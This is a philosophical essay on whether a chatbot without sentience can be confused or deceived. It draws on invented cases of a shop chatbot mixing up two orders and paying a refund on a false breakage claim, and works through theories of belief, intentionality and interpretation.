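# Whether a chatbot without sentience can be confused or deceived, and what makes an exchange with it succeed

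## What it is to be confused, to be deceived and to lack sentience

A conversational interface is a computer system that takes requests and answers in ordinary language. A phone menu that lets callers say "billing" or "repairs" is a simple example. Chatbots built on language models, such as ChatGPT, are far more flexible. People say that such a system got confused, that somebody tricked it or that the conversation went well, much as they would about a shop assistant. Taken literally, these remarks imply that the system has a mind, or at least does some of what minds do. It is not obvious what they can mean if the system feels nothing.

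Two invented cases illustrate the problem. In the two-orders case, Ana has bought a lamp (order 1041) and a kettle (order 1047) from an online shop. She tells the shop's chatbot that she wants to return the kettle. The chatbot quotes the kettle's price with the lamp's delivery date, then cancels the lamp. Ana complains that it got confused. In the false-claim case, another customer tells the chatbot that a kettle arrived broken, although it is intact. The chatbot pays a refund, and the customer boasts to a friend about tricking it.

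The shop cancelled the wrong order and paid for a breakage that never happened, so something clearly went wrong both times. It is unclear whether the chatbot was literally "confused" and "tricked", or whether those words are just a convenient way to describe the damage.

### Three senses of "confused"

Felt confusion is the experience of being puzzled or at a loss. Psychologists who study learning have examined it most closely. D'Mello and Graesser (2014), in *Confusion*, propose that it is what a person feels when new information does not fit what they already know, or when a plan runs into an impasse. In one of their experiments, people studied illustrated texts about doorbells, toasters and other devices. They reported more confusion when they also had to work out the cause of a breakdown, such as a doorbell that gives a short ding and then goes silent, than when there was no breakdown.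 In other experiments, learners became more confused when two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student, gave conflicting opinions of a piece of research. Researchers disagree about whether confusion is an emotion or some other kind of feeling, but on either view someone has to feel it.

A mix-up, by contrast, consists in treating two things as one, or one thing as two, whether or not anyone feels anything. *Confusion is corruptive belief in false identity* (Unnsteinsson, 2016) uses an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Bill and Biff are identical twins, and an acquaintance has met each of them many times but never both together. Suppose the twins have arranged this so that the acquaintance believes in a single man called Phil. In a more everyday version, from *Separatory Confusion Does Not Corrupt* (Radulescu, 2026), a child mistakes her two teddy bears for one and asks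 for "Bill" when she wants to play. Neither the acquaintance nor the child is puzzled. If the acquaintance ever is, it will probably be on seeing both twins together, which is also when the mix-up starts to end.

Unnsteinsson extends the notion of confusion to animals. A dog with a bone in its mouth may take the bone's reflection in a pond for a second bone, and a dog chasing two rabbits may take them for one if it sees only one at a time. Unnsteinsson holds that confusion is a false belief, while Millikan holds that it is a distinct kind of error, but both accounts cover creatures that could never say what they had got wrong. Unnsteinsson also remarks that English speakers seem to use "confusion" only when the confused party bears some responsibility. He sets this restriction aside as arbitrary, but it may still affect what Ana means, since her complaint sounds like blame.

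Confusion can also mean disordered conduct, which is speech or action that, to an observer, no longer fits the situation. Nurses use the word this way when they call a patient confused. They often mean delirium, a sudden disturbance of attention and thinking that is common among older people in hospital. *Delirium in German Nursing Homes* (2026) reports that only one of the fifteen nurses interviewed regularly used the medical term. The others tended to use terms such as "acute confusion", based on the symptoms they saw or the causes they presumed.

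The formal instruments also rely largely on what an observer can see and hear. *The Neecham Confusion Scale and the Delirium Observation Screening Scale* (van Gemert and Schuurmans, 2007) compares two scales that nurses fill in during ordinary care. The Delirium Observation Screening Scale has 13 items, and three or more points indicate delirium. The nurse notes, among other things, whether the patient dozes off during conversation, pulls at tubes, or gives answers that do not fit the question. The NEECHAM scale adds vital signs, oxygen level and continence. Neither scale requires the nurse to ask whether the patient feels confused. A more recent study, *Frequent in dementia, deadliest without it* (Umoh, Avelino-Silva and colleagues, 2026), followed 2,556 patients in 43 hospitals. Its raters similarly judged "disorganised thinking" by how coherently patients conversed and how they answered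 a few brief probe questions.

*The subjective experiences of patients recovering from delirium in acute geriatric care* (Tietgen, Behnen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 77 patients who had had delirium. Of these, 66 recalled feeling confused and 52 recalled fear or anxiety, though the first figure needs some caution because the paper's discussion says about a third could not recall the delirium. So people who act confused usually feel confused too. The case is relevant to chatbots because clinicians can still call a patient confused without first settling what the patient feels.

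Observers can also misjudge how a confused person feels. In *Words and Language Matter*, Alsaba, Hullick and colleagues (2026) want emergency doctors to stop using the phrase "pleasantly confused", which some use for patients who are muddled but calm. Patients consistently describe delirium as unpleasant and often distressing, even when they showed no agitation, so an observer who relies on their calm appearance can miss their distress. A chatbot that prints "Sorry, I got confused" can lead people to make the opposite mistake and assume a feeling that isn't there.

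There is no good number for how far conduct and feeling diverge. Earlier validation studies, which van Gemert and Schuurmans summarise, found that NEECHAM scores correlate at 0.40 to 0.44 with patients' own reports of confusion, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But the scores correlate at only 0.43 to 0.46 with nurses' reports of confusion, so the weak correlation with patients' reports may have as much to do with the scale as with any difference between behaving confused and feeling confused.

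Individual cases are better evidence that the three senses are distinct. The student who frowns over the silent doorbell feels confused but has mixed nothing up and is behaving sensibly. The twins' acquaintance has mixed them up but feels fine, and would score zero on a nurse's checklist. A patient who keeps dozing off and pulling at a drip need not have mistaken a person or thing for something else, although the checklist also includes an item for that mistake.

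People also call texts and arguments confused. An essay is confused if it uses "freedom" for two different things and shifts from one to the other. This use of the word matters here because a chatbot's output is text. Camp (2002) partly explains it. On his account, language that treats two things as one cannot be true or false, but reasoning in that language can still be valid or invalid, so we can examine the logic of a confused passage in its own right. The reply to Ana is a confused text by any ordinary standard. That alone does not make the chatbot confused, just as a confused essay does not make the machine that printed it confused.

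### Deceiving, and what it does to the victim

Unlike Ana's case, the false-claim case involves a second party who means to deceive, as the word "tricked" implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives what it calls the traditional definition, that to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Philosophers have proposed several amendments, most of which still require a false belief.

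On this definition "deceive" is a success verb, like "persuade" or "cure". A person can lie without being believed, but to deceive someone is to bring about a state in the victim. Deception does not require words. The encyclopedia's example is packing a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief, and in the shop's case a doctored photograph of a cracked kettle would work as well as a sentence. The victim can be anything that can have beliefs, which may include chimpanzees, dogs and infants.

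In the false-claim case, by contrast, the kettle is intact, and the customer knows this but says it is broken in order to get the money. The customer has done everything that deception requires of the deceiver. Whether the chatbot was deceived depends on whether it came to believe that the kettle was broken. If it cannot believe anything, then the customer tried to deceive it and got paid, but did not deceive it.

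### Sentience, belief and representation

Sentience is the capacity for felt experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness. In Thomas Nagel's commonly used description, there is something it is like to be a sentient creature. Some writers use "sentience" more narrowly, to mean the capacity for pleasure and pain. Whether present chatbots are sentient in either sense is disputed, but the question here is whether a chatbot without sentience can be confused or deceived.

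A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can do so wrongly. For example, an internal state of Unnsteinsson's second dog has the function of tracking one rabbit, but it ends up tracking two when the rabbits change places behind a rock. A belief is a state of taking something to be true. The two notions are close, but representing something is not enough for believing it, because a person can picture a broken kettle without believing that any kettle is broken.

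One account of belief looks only at behaviour. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) defines belief for artificial agents in a way meant to avoid arguments about whether such agents have minds. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true and would have acted differently had it known the proposition to be false. In the paper's example, a war game, a signaller is either strong or weak and always chooses to defend, so its opponent cannot tell which it is and never attacks. The opponent would also hold back if it knew the signaller was strong, but would attack if it knew the signaller was weak. By this definition, the opponent believes the signaller is strong, and that belief is false when the signaller is weak.

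The chatbot in the false-claim case appears to pass the same test. It paid out as though it knew that the kettle was broken, and if the shop has set it up sensibly, it would have refused had it known that the kettle was fine. But the test may be too easy to pass, since a web form with a box marked "arrived damaged" might pass too, depending on what counts as knowledge in a web form. Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify what an agent believes.

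Other philosophers think that belief requires a conscious subject. A particular belief can exist without being conscious at the time, since people keep their beliefs in dreamless sleep. Mix-ups seem to be another example. The twins' acquaintance has never entertained the thought that Bill is Biff, but in The Brains Blog's *Confusion and Reference*, a post about his later book, Unnsteinsson treats such a belief as an implicit attitude, one that theorists postulate to explain what the person thinks and does. However, sleepers wake up and the acquaintance is conscious all along, so these examples don't settle the disputed question of whether something that is never conscious could have any beliefs.

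A similar dispute about understanding suggests why the question is so hard to settle. In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) imagine a chatbot called Z that does as well as people on every language test anyone could devise, seemingly without any subjective experience. People who say Z understands take understanding to be expert performance, while those who say it doesn't also require subjective experience. A third group objects that Z is impossible, because nothing could perform so well without being conscious. Goldstein and Stanovsky conclude that the first two groups define understanding differently, and they decline to pick a definition. Belief may well require less than understanding does, so the parallel is loose. Still, people who disagree about whether the chatbot could have believed the customer may agree on every fact about how it behaves.

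### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. Training on a huge body of text tunes these values to predict how a text continues, and further training tunes them to continue it as a helpful assistant would. When Ana types her request, the shop's software assembles a text called the context. It contains the shop's instructions, the conversation so far and any records the software has fetched, in her case those of orders 1041 and 1047. The software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually from among the likelier candidates, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. To cancel an order, the model produces a line in a fixed format containing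 the order number, and ordinary software carries out the instruction. Unless the shop has added a check, nothing in this process guarantees that the price and the date in one sentence come from the same record. In a scripted system, a programmer has written the questions, branches and reply templates in advance. Ana presses 2 for returns and keys in 1047, and the program looks up that order and copies its price and date into the template. It is unlikely to put the lamp's date beside the kettle's price unless the code or the database contains a mistake, but it cannot handle a request that the programmer did not foresee.

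If the shop's chatbot feels nothing, it cannot feel confused. It seems easier to call it confused in the sense of disordered conduct, since anyone can see that an answer does not fit the question. Whether it mixed up Ana's two orders is harder to decide. That depends on whether it treated them as one order or merely printed the wrong date and the wrong number, and on whether a thing without experience can treat anything as being one thing or another.

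A second question is what an exchange with such a system must achieve to succeed. Ana's exchange went badly. The false-claim exchange went smoothly, in that every reply fitted the message before it and the customer got what they wanted, but the shop lost the price of a kettle. If that exchange does not count as a success, then success cannot be measured by how smoothly the conversation goes.

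## The view that only a conscious being can be confused

A chatbot that feels nothing cannot feel puzzled. Some philosophers would go further and say that it cannot mix up two orders or believe a false story about a kettle either, because only a conscious being can have thoughts about orders and kettles. Two separate arguments support the view that only a conscious being can be confused, and they are easily conflated. The argument from feeling is that confusion is an emotion. It is hard to resist, but it covers only one sense of the word. The argument from content is that a mistake about a kettle requires a state that is about the kettle, and that only a conscious being can have such a state. This argument would also rule out mix-ups and deception, but it depends on a disputed claim about what makes a state about anything. Neither argument applies to disordered conduct, which an observer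 can judge from outside.

### The argument from feeling

Psychologists often class confusion as an epistemic emotion, an emotion about what one knows or fails to know. Paul Silvia groups it with surprise and interest, and D'Mello and Graesser tried to produce it in the laboratory with faulty doorbells and conflicting advice. The argument from this classification is that confusion is an emotion, emotions are feelings, and a chatbot without sentience has no feelings, so it is never confused.

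Not everyone accepts that emotions are feelings. Reuter's *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, a review of research on how ordinary people think about conscious states, sets out the main philosophical theories of emotion. According to one, sadness is a bodily feeling, a sense of having no energy left; according to another, it is an evaluative belief, the judgement that one has lost something. If emotions are beliefs of this kind, confusion might be the judgement that one's information does not make sense, and people often make judgements without feeling anything in particular. But a chatbot would then have to make a judgement to be confused, and defenders of the argument from content deny that it can.

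Even if emotions are feelings, the argument applies only to felt confusion. It doesn't cover the mistake of the twins' acquaintance, who thinks Bill and Biff are one man but doesn't feel puzzled. Ana is complaining about a similar mistake. Even if the shop persuaded her that its chatbot has no feelings, she would still want to know why it mistook the lamp for the kettle.

### The argument from content

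Philosophers call the aboutness of mental states *intentionality*, which has no special connection with doing things on purpose. Ana's belief that her kettle has arrived is about the kettle. Mixing up two things seems to require intentionality, because one has to have them in mind somehow to take one for the other. A parcel that slides off a conveyor belt into the wrong crate has not mixed up the crates. According to the argument from content, only something capable of consciousness can have states of its own that are about anything. If so, a system without sentience has no such states and cannot mix things up. Nor could anyone deceive it, because a false belief, such as that the kettle is broken, has to be about something.

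John Searle gave the best-known defence of this link between aboutness and consciousness. A thirsty person's thirst is about water regardless of what anyone else thinks, and Searle calls this intrinsic or original intentionality. The sentence "I am thirsty" has derived intentionality, because it is about thirst only because English speakers use it that way. A gardener who says that the lawn is thirsty ascribes only as-if intentionality, since the lawn behaves in some ways like a thirsty thing but wants nothing. On this scheme, the words "your kettle" in the chatbot's reply are about a kettle by derived intentionality. If somebody says that the chatbot *thought* the lamp was the kettle, Searle would call that as-if intentionality.

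His Chinese room thought experiment supports the classification. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives Chinese writing and uses a rulebook to choose symbols to send back, so that the replies seem to come from someone who understands. Goldstein and Stanovsky quote Searle's later explanation that the experiment shows implementing a program is not enough by itself for consciousness or intentionality. Suppose Ana's request had gone into the room in Chinese, and the person had cancelled the lamp after reading the wrong line of the rulebook. He would have mixed up two lines of a book, but not a lamp and a kettle, because he doesn't know the conversation is about either. Critics have long replied that he is only one part of the room, and that the understanding could belong to the whole. Searle therefore needs a reason beyond the thought experiment to link aboutness to consciousness.

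Searle's argument depends on what he calls aspectual shape. People represent things in some ways and not in others. Someone who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H2O, although water is H2O. Anything she does to get water also gets her H2O, so in Searle's view neither her behaviour nor her nerve cells, described from outside, determine which she wants. Her conscious desire does, because she is aware of wanting water. A desire she is not currently conscious of must also have an aspectual shape, or it would not be that particular desire. Searle concludes that it has one only because it could become conscious. He calls this the connection principle: every unconscious state that is really about something must be accessible in principle to consciousness.

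The principle bears on mix-ups because a mix-up depends on how someone represents things. The twins' acquaintance, for example, represents two men as one. If only possible consciousness can determine how a state represents its object, then nothing determines this in an insentient chatbot, so there is no fact about whether the chatbot took orders 1041 and 1047 for a single order or just printed the wrong number.

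The argument is weakest in its claim that behaviour cannot distinguish a desire for water from a desire for H2O. Someone who wants water and has never heard of H2O will look blank when a waiter offers her a glass of H2O, so her behaviour does seem to distinguish the two desires. A defender of Searle can answer that her reactions also need interpreting, and that some other interpretation would always fit. But this is a general doubt about whether any behaviour can determine any meaning, and it will not persuade philosophers who think that behaviour and surroundings together can do so.

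Uriah Kriegel describes a phenomenal intentionality research programme that builds on the same idea. Its members hold that the basic kind of aboutness comes from experience. A visual experience is about a red kettle, roughly, because of what it is like to have it. On this view, other states are about things only if they are suitably related to experiences, though not necessarily in the way Searle proposed. If it is enough that a conscious person could interpret the state, a chatbot's states might get some content from the people who use it, as printed words do. Whether such content is enough for a mix-up would still be an open question.

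### Unconscious beliefs and zombies

Searle's principle allows for unconscious beliefs, such as the acquaintance's belief that Bill is Biff, so they are not counterexamples to the argument from content. If someone asked the acquaintance whether he met the same man on Monday and Friday, he would consciously think that he did. His unconscious state counts as a belief because it could lead to this conscious thought, and the same is true of the beliefs of a person in dreamless sleep. An insentient chatbot's states cannot lead to conscious thoughts, so a defender of the argument can accept unconscious beliefs in people and still deny that the chatbot has beliefs.

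States that can never become conscious are a harder case. Some linguists explain speech by unconscious rules that no speaker can bring to mind. If the connection principle is right, such rules are not mental at all. In *Consciousness and accessibility*, a commentary on Searle, Block doubts that many people in cognitive science care whether such rules are mental. An engineer could likewise try to find out whether the shop's chatbot keeps track of the two orders separately, without deciding whether the chatbot has a mind.

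The words "in principle" are also ambiguous. If they mean that the creature, built as it is, could become aware of the state, then the principle excludes much of what cognitive scientists study. If they also cover what might happen after brain surgery or a complete redesign, it is unclear why a chatbot's states should fail the test, since someone might one day connect them to a conscious mind.

Philosophers also test the argument with zombies, creatures that are just like conscious people in physical make-up, functioning and behaviour but have no experiences. Suppose Ana had a zombie twin who bought a kettle, tried to return it and complained in exactly her words. Searle has to say that the twin has no beliefs about kettles, however well such beliefs would explain her behaviour.

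Smithies (2012), in *The mental lives of zombies*, also denies that a zombie could think, but on different grounds. He holds that there are good empirical reasons to reject Searle's link between consciousness and intentionality. On his account, a zombie cannot think because it cannot be rational, and cognition, which includes believing and reasoning, requires rationality.

On this view, a chatbot without sentience may be able to represent an order, even wrongly, but it cannot believe anything about the order. It therefore cannot have mixed up Ana's orders if confusion is a false belief, as Unnsteinsson holds, though it perhaps could have if Millikan is right that confusion is a distinct kind of error. In either case, the customer with the intact kettle cannot have deceived it, because deception requires a false belief.

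Smithies accepts unconscious representation because our best scientific theories include it, but it is not obvious that he can still deny that zombies are rational. In *Book Symposium*, a discussion of Smithies's later book, Raleigh asks whether the same motive would support ascribing rationality to them. Treating zombie Ana as reasoning would be just as useful for predicting what she will do next as treating her as representing.

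A chatbot is not a zombie in this sense, because it does not duplicate anybody. If even a perfect duplicate of Ana lacked beliefs because it was not conscious, an insentient chatbot would lack them too. But if the duplicate had beliefs, the chatbot might still lack them for another reason, such as being too erratic. People's immediate reactions to zombie stories are also a poor guide. Reuter cites work by Fischer and Sytsma suggesting that the word "zombie" itself prompts some of these reactions, because people think of its usual meaning.

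### Superficialism and the chatbot Z

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, defends a theory on which a believer's inner workings do not matter in themselves. Superficialism about belief is the view that whether something believes a proposition depends entirely on facts near the surface, such as how it acts and would act, and not on its brain or its underlying design. On a purely behavioural version, a thing made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted and reacted exactly like a person who believes this. (Schwitzgebel does not think such a thing is physically possible.)

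Schwitzgebel's own version counts experience as part of the surface. On this version, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to think less of a friend's taste on seeing her in a pair, and to feel revolted by the sight. He includes the feelings because people who ascribe beliefs want to know what others inwardly think as well as what they will do. A thing with no experiences could therefore be at best an in-between believer, one that fits an important part of the pattern and misses another. Schwitzgebel does not insist on this, and he has no strong objection to a practical defence of the behavioural version, on which the right behaviour would be enough.

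So Searle would say that the chatbot had no belief about the customer's kettle, while Schwitzgebel could say that it partly had one. For everyday purposes he proposes a substitute, belief*, which requires the behaviour but not consciousness. Roughly, the chatbot would believe* that the kettle was broken if it consistently said so when asked, relied on it when working out what to do next, rarely produced anything that contradicted it, and held to it until new evidence came in.

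A chatbot can fail this test. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In a single reply, it answered iron, then counted along the row and arrived at cobalt. He concluded that language models of the time had no settled belief* on such matters, though they probably did on well-known facts such as the capital of France. Those models are now old, but the test still applies. If Ana's chatbot calls 1041 the lamp in one line and the kettle in the next, it may have no stable belief* that the two orders are one. In that case it would be too inconsistent to count as mixed up, at least in the way the twins' acquaintance is.

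Schwitzgebel also imagines a robot nursing assistant that knows* which drawer holds a patient's pills. Someone moves the pills while the robot is away, and at pill time it rolls to the old drawer. People will naturally say it thinks the pills are still there, and he expects them to drop the asterisk soon. The false-claim case is similar, except that the customer misleads the chatbot with a sentence.

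Chatbot Z does well on every possible test, seemingly without experience, so unsteady performance does not complicate its case. Goldstein and Stanovsky suggest extending their question about understanding to other human traits, such as empathy, and it can also be extended to confusion. They assume that Z fails only where people would fail too, so it can still make a mistake that anyone would make. Suppose Z meets the twins Bill and Biff many times, never together, and greets each of them as Phil. Researchers who go by performance should say that Z has confused the twins, because it does everything a confused person does, while those who require experience should say that Z has not mistaken anyone for someone else.

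Some readers will object that the answer depends on how Z works, not on whether it has experiences, since Z might just look up its replies in an enormous table. Goldstein and Stanovsky answer that a finite table cannot cover the unlimited number of texts that people can write, so such a machine would fail on some of them and would not be Z. This rules out the table, but the workings of a real chatbot may still matter, because real chatbots do fail, and two of them could make the same error for different reasons.

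### What people say about companies, robots and chatbots

If "confused" always implies a feeling, then "the chatbot was confused, though it felt nothing" is a contradiction. Whether "confused" always implies a feeling depends partly on usage, and experimental philosophers have studied how people use some related words.

Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) asked people to rate sentences about a company from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Reuter reports that "Acme Corporation intends to release a new product this January" averaged 6.3, while a sentence in which Acme experiences great joy averaged 3.7. In Scientific American, Knobe groups "getting depressed" with great joy. He takes the results to suggest that people apply some psychological concepts to companies without supposing that companies are conscious. The ratings for regret are more relevant to the word "confused". People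 rated "Acme Corporation regrets its recent decision" at 6.1 but "Acme Corporation feels regret" at only 2.8, which suggests that an emotion word can sound natural even when it doesn't imply a feeling.

But those two sentences differ in more than the word "feels", since only one mentions what the regret is about. Adam Arico (2010) varied the two separately, using sentences in which McDonald's was upset or was feeling upset, with or without "about the court's ruling". Adding the ruling made a substantial difference to how natural the sentences sounded, but adding "feeling" made none. "It confused my kettle with my lamp" may likewise sound more natural of a machine than "it got confused", but this is a guess, because Arico's sentences were about being upset rather than confused. Companies are also an awkward comparison, since a person who says that McDonald's is upset may mean the people who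 run it.

Robots are closer to chatbots. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery (2010) described a robot that either told colours apart or avoided harmful stimuli. On a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"), people without philosophical training gave an average of 5.15 for whether it saw red and 2.54 for whether it felt pain. Participants with a background in philosophy gave 3.48 for seeing red. Critics replied that "see red" can mean merely detecting a colour, but when Sytsma and a colleague asked whether the robot *experienced* red, the ratings hardly changed. Ordinary speakers evidently do not divide mental states into felt and unfelt ones as philosophers do. Reuter also mentions a study of texts in which people distinguished being angry, happy or sad from feeling that way. If people treat "confused" similarly, they could call something confused without implying that it feels confused.

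In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) tested words central to deception. He recruited 399 people online in the United States and kept 333 after attention and comprehension checks. Each read one of four versions of a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist, who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. Ken thinks the manager is in her office but tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. In half the versions she is there, and in the other half she has gone out without Ken's knowledge, so what he says happens to be true.

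When the statement was false, 92% said that the human Ken had lied, and 92% said the same of the robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said that the human had lied and 64% said that the robot had, a difference that was not statistically significant. Roughly three quarters or more of every group thought that Ken intended to deceive the guest, although when the statement was true, people ascribed this intention more readily to the human. They blamed the robot about as much as the human.

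However, the story itself states that Ken "thinks" the manager is in her office, whether Ken is a man or a machine, so participants who went along with it had already accepted a robot with beliefs. The experiment shows that people can follow such a story and judge the robot by normal standards, but it is weaker evidence that they would credit the robot with beliefs unprompted. Kneer cites mixed evidence from other studies. In one, most people declined the option of putting a machine's "knowledge" in scare quotes. In another, participants were unwilling to say that a machine that had made a painting believed it was making one. The robot in Kneer's experiment is also the deceiver, whereas in the false-claim case the machine would be deceived.

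Many people may think that chatbots do have feelings. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, cites surveys from 2024 and 2025 in which most participants claimed that ChatGPT was conscious. Someone who believes that could call a chatbot confused and mean that it felt puzzled. Their use of the word would then not be evidence that something can be confused without feeling confused.

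The surveys also do not show that the participants believed what they said. Peters's conceptual analysis distinguishes ten attitudes that might lie behind the same words. A company may describe its product as caring to sell it, while stating on a help page that the product is not sentient. A user may play along because the conversation is more fun that way. Another may treat the chatbot as conscious as a precaution, without judging that it is. Others sincerely believe it is conscious, and a few may be deluded. The surveys relied on self-reports, which makes these attitudes hard to tell apart.

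The way people use "confused" can show what the word means, and so whether Ana contradicts herself if she calls the chatbot confused and adds that it feels nothing. It cannot show whether the chatbot has any state about her kettle, just as the popularity of "the sun rises" does not show what the sun does. A better test of the meaning than counting who says "confused" would be to tell people like Ana that the chatbot has no experiences, make sure they accept this, and ask whether they want to take the word back. Those who do had a feeling in mind or thought that confusion requires one, while those who reply that the chatbot still mixed up the orders were using the word for the mistake.

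## The view that a system is confused if that explains its behaviour

Ana may have a practical reason to say that the shop's chatbot mixed up her orders, even if she accepts that it feels nothing. The description helps her guess what the chatbot will get wrong next and what she could type to correct it. Some philosophers think that a system's beliefs are just those it would need to have for its behaviour to make sense as a rational agent's. On their view, a chatbot without sentience could be confused if calling it confused explains what it does.

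### Dennett's three stances

The best-known defender of this approach is the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *design stance* predicts from what the thing is for, assuming it works properly, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside it. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its information, and what it ought to want, given its purposes, and then expect it to do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true.

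Suppose that Ana's lamp (order 1041) cost £60 and is due on Friday, and that her kettle (order 1047) cost £35 and arrived last week. Predicting the chatbot's reply from the physical stance would mean following electrical currents through a data centre's processors, which nobody could do in practice. From the design stance, the chatbot is meant to look up the order a customer asks about, so it should quote £35 and last week's date and arrange a return for 1047. That prediction fails, and until an engineer finds out which part isn't working, someone taking the design stance can add only that something isn't.

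From the intentional stance, the chatbot wants to do what Ana asked but takes 1041 and 1047 to be the same order. This explains why it quoted the kettle's price with the lamp's date and why it cancelled the lamp. It also predicts that the chatbot will say one if Ana asks how many orders she has, and that it will offer to reinstate the lamp if she tells it there are two.

Programmers already reason this way about language models. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a user who says that Gemini, Google's model, is getting confused and thinks he is managing his project's software packages with one tool when he is using another. He therefore decides to name the right tool in his next prompt. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it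 does, so having a belief is a matter of degree.

### Interpretationism

Philosophers call the general view *interpretationism*. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes it roughly as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. People meet this condition, unlike apples. Interpretationists mean that a system that meets it really has beliefs, not merely that we may talk as if it did. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's claim that a system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

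According to Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. Cancelling order 1041 would help to return the kettle only if 1041 were the order for the kettle. So if the chatbot's goal in cancelling it was to return the kettle, it believed that 1041 was the order for the kettle.

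This inference depends on the chatbot's goal. If its goal were to end conversations quickly, it might cancel any order, and an observer could not tell from the cancellation what it took 1041 to be. Smith and colleagues argue that this problem is worse for language models than for animals. An observer can usually guess that an animal wants to eat, flee, fight or mate, and can infer its beliefs from there, but researchers disagree about what a language model wants, or whether it wants anything. In pure conversation there is also little difference between what a model says and what it does, so an observer cannot check its words against its actions. The shop's chatbot is easier to interpret in this respect because it also cancels orders and pays refunds.

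Interpretationism does not require sentience for belief, because it defines belief only in terms of behaviour and rationality. Lederman and Mahowald stress that this distinguishes it from views on which beliefs presuppose consciousness. On this view, Ana's zombie twin would believe that her kettle had arrived, because that belief explains the twin's behaviour as well as it explains Ana's, though Searle would deny that the twin believes it.

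Interpretationists can reply that people ascribe beliefs to explain and predict behaviour, and that these ascriptions succeed whether or not there is any experience. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) partly supports this reply. It argues that the everyday habit of ascribing beliefs to language models is a reasonable starting point, though later evidence could overturn it, because belief makes few metaphysical demands. It recommends more caution about consciousness, which is more metaphysically demanding. But this argument is unlikely to persuade Searle, who would reject the premise that belief demands so little.

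### Whether language models meet the condition

Lederman and Mahowald's own argument starts from the fact that a language model can make up a new name for a new thing and go on using it. Nobody had used that name for that thing before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from human text. This is a problem for the view that a model's words have meaning only because it took them from text that people wrote, much as a photocopy is meaningful because the original was. Lederman and Mahowald argue that such behaviour is easier to explain by attributing beliefs and intentions to the model than by describing its workings. They conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that language models have beliefs.

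Goldstein and Levinstein look at whether models behave like agents with goals. They cite experiments in which versions of ChatGPT played the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The older version tended to offer more if it had previously received offers, and the newer version tended to ask for less as a responder if it had previously made them. A person who had learned something from playing the other role might change their play in the same way.

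Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, provide more striking evidence. They break a job into parts, write a plan, test the result and try again when it fails. A natural explanation is that the agent wants to meet the user's specification and has beliefs about the code's current state. Goldstein and Levinstein still consider the evidence inconclusive, because the user sets the agent's goals, each new session begins without memories of the last, and an agent's apparent goals may be a patchwork of tendencies from different stages of training.

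They regard instability as potentially the most serious problem. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. This would be enough for Ana's case, because the supposed confusion lasts for a single conversation. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour, and that the model does not always say what it believes. If that is right, the chatbot's statement that Ana's order is due on Friday is weaker evidence that it believes so.

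### Why confusion is a special difficulty

Even if language models have beliefs, attributing confusion to them is a separate problem. Interpretation assumes that the subject is mostly rational, but a confused subject says inconsistent things.

Suppose the chatbot tells Ana, "Your order cost £35 and is due on Friday." If "your order" refers to the kettle, the date is wrong, and if it refers to the lamp, the price is wrong. A generous interpreter could say that the phrase refers to the kettle when the chatbot gives the price and to the lamp when it gives the date. Everything the chatbot said would then be true, but the chatbot would have changed the phrase's meaning mid-sentence, as a confused essay does with "freedom". The interpreter could instead attribute to the chatbot the belief that 1041 and 1047 are the same order. But a rational agent that had both records, with different numbers and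 dates, should not believe that.

Each interpretation attributes some error or lapse in reasoning to the chatbot. The more an interpreter insists on rationality, the harder it is to say that the chatbot is confused at all.

### Camp's ant keeper

In *Confusion*, Camp offers a way to treat a confused person as a good reasoner without counting what they say as true. His example is Fred, who buys an ant colony after hearing that it contains one big ant and many small ones. It actually contains two big ants, Ant A and Ant B. Fred names "the big ant" Charley, and from then on talks and reasons about Charley.

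Suppose Fred sees Ant A by the water and later notices that Ant B has a damaged leg. He concludes that an ant with a damaged leg has been to the water, though neither big ant fits that description. If "Charley" refers to a different ant in each premise, Fred has equivocated, and his argument is invalid. But it seems wrong to accuse him of equivocating, because he took the same steps anyone would take about a single ant and has no reason to suspect there are two.

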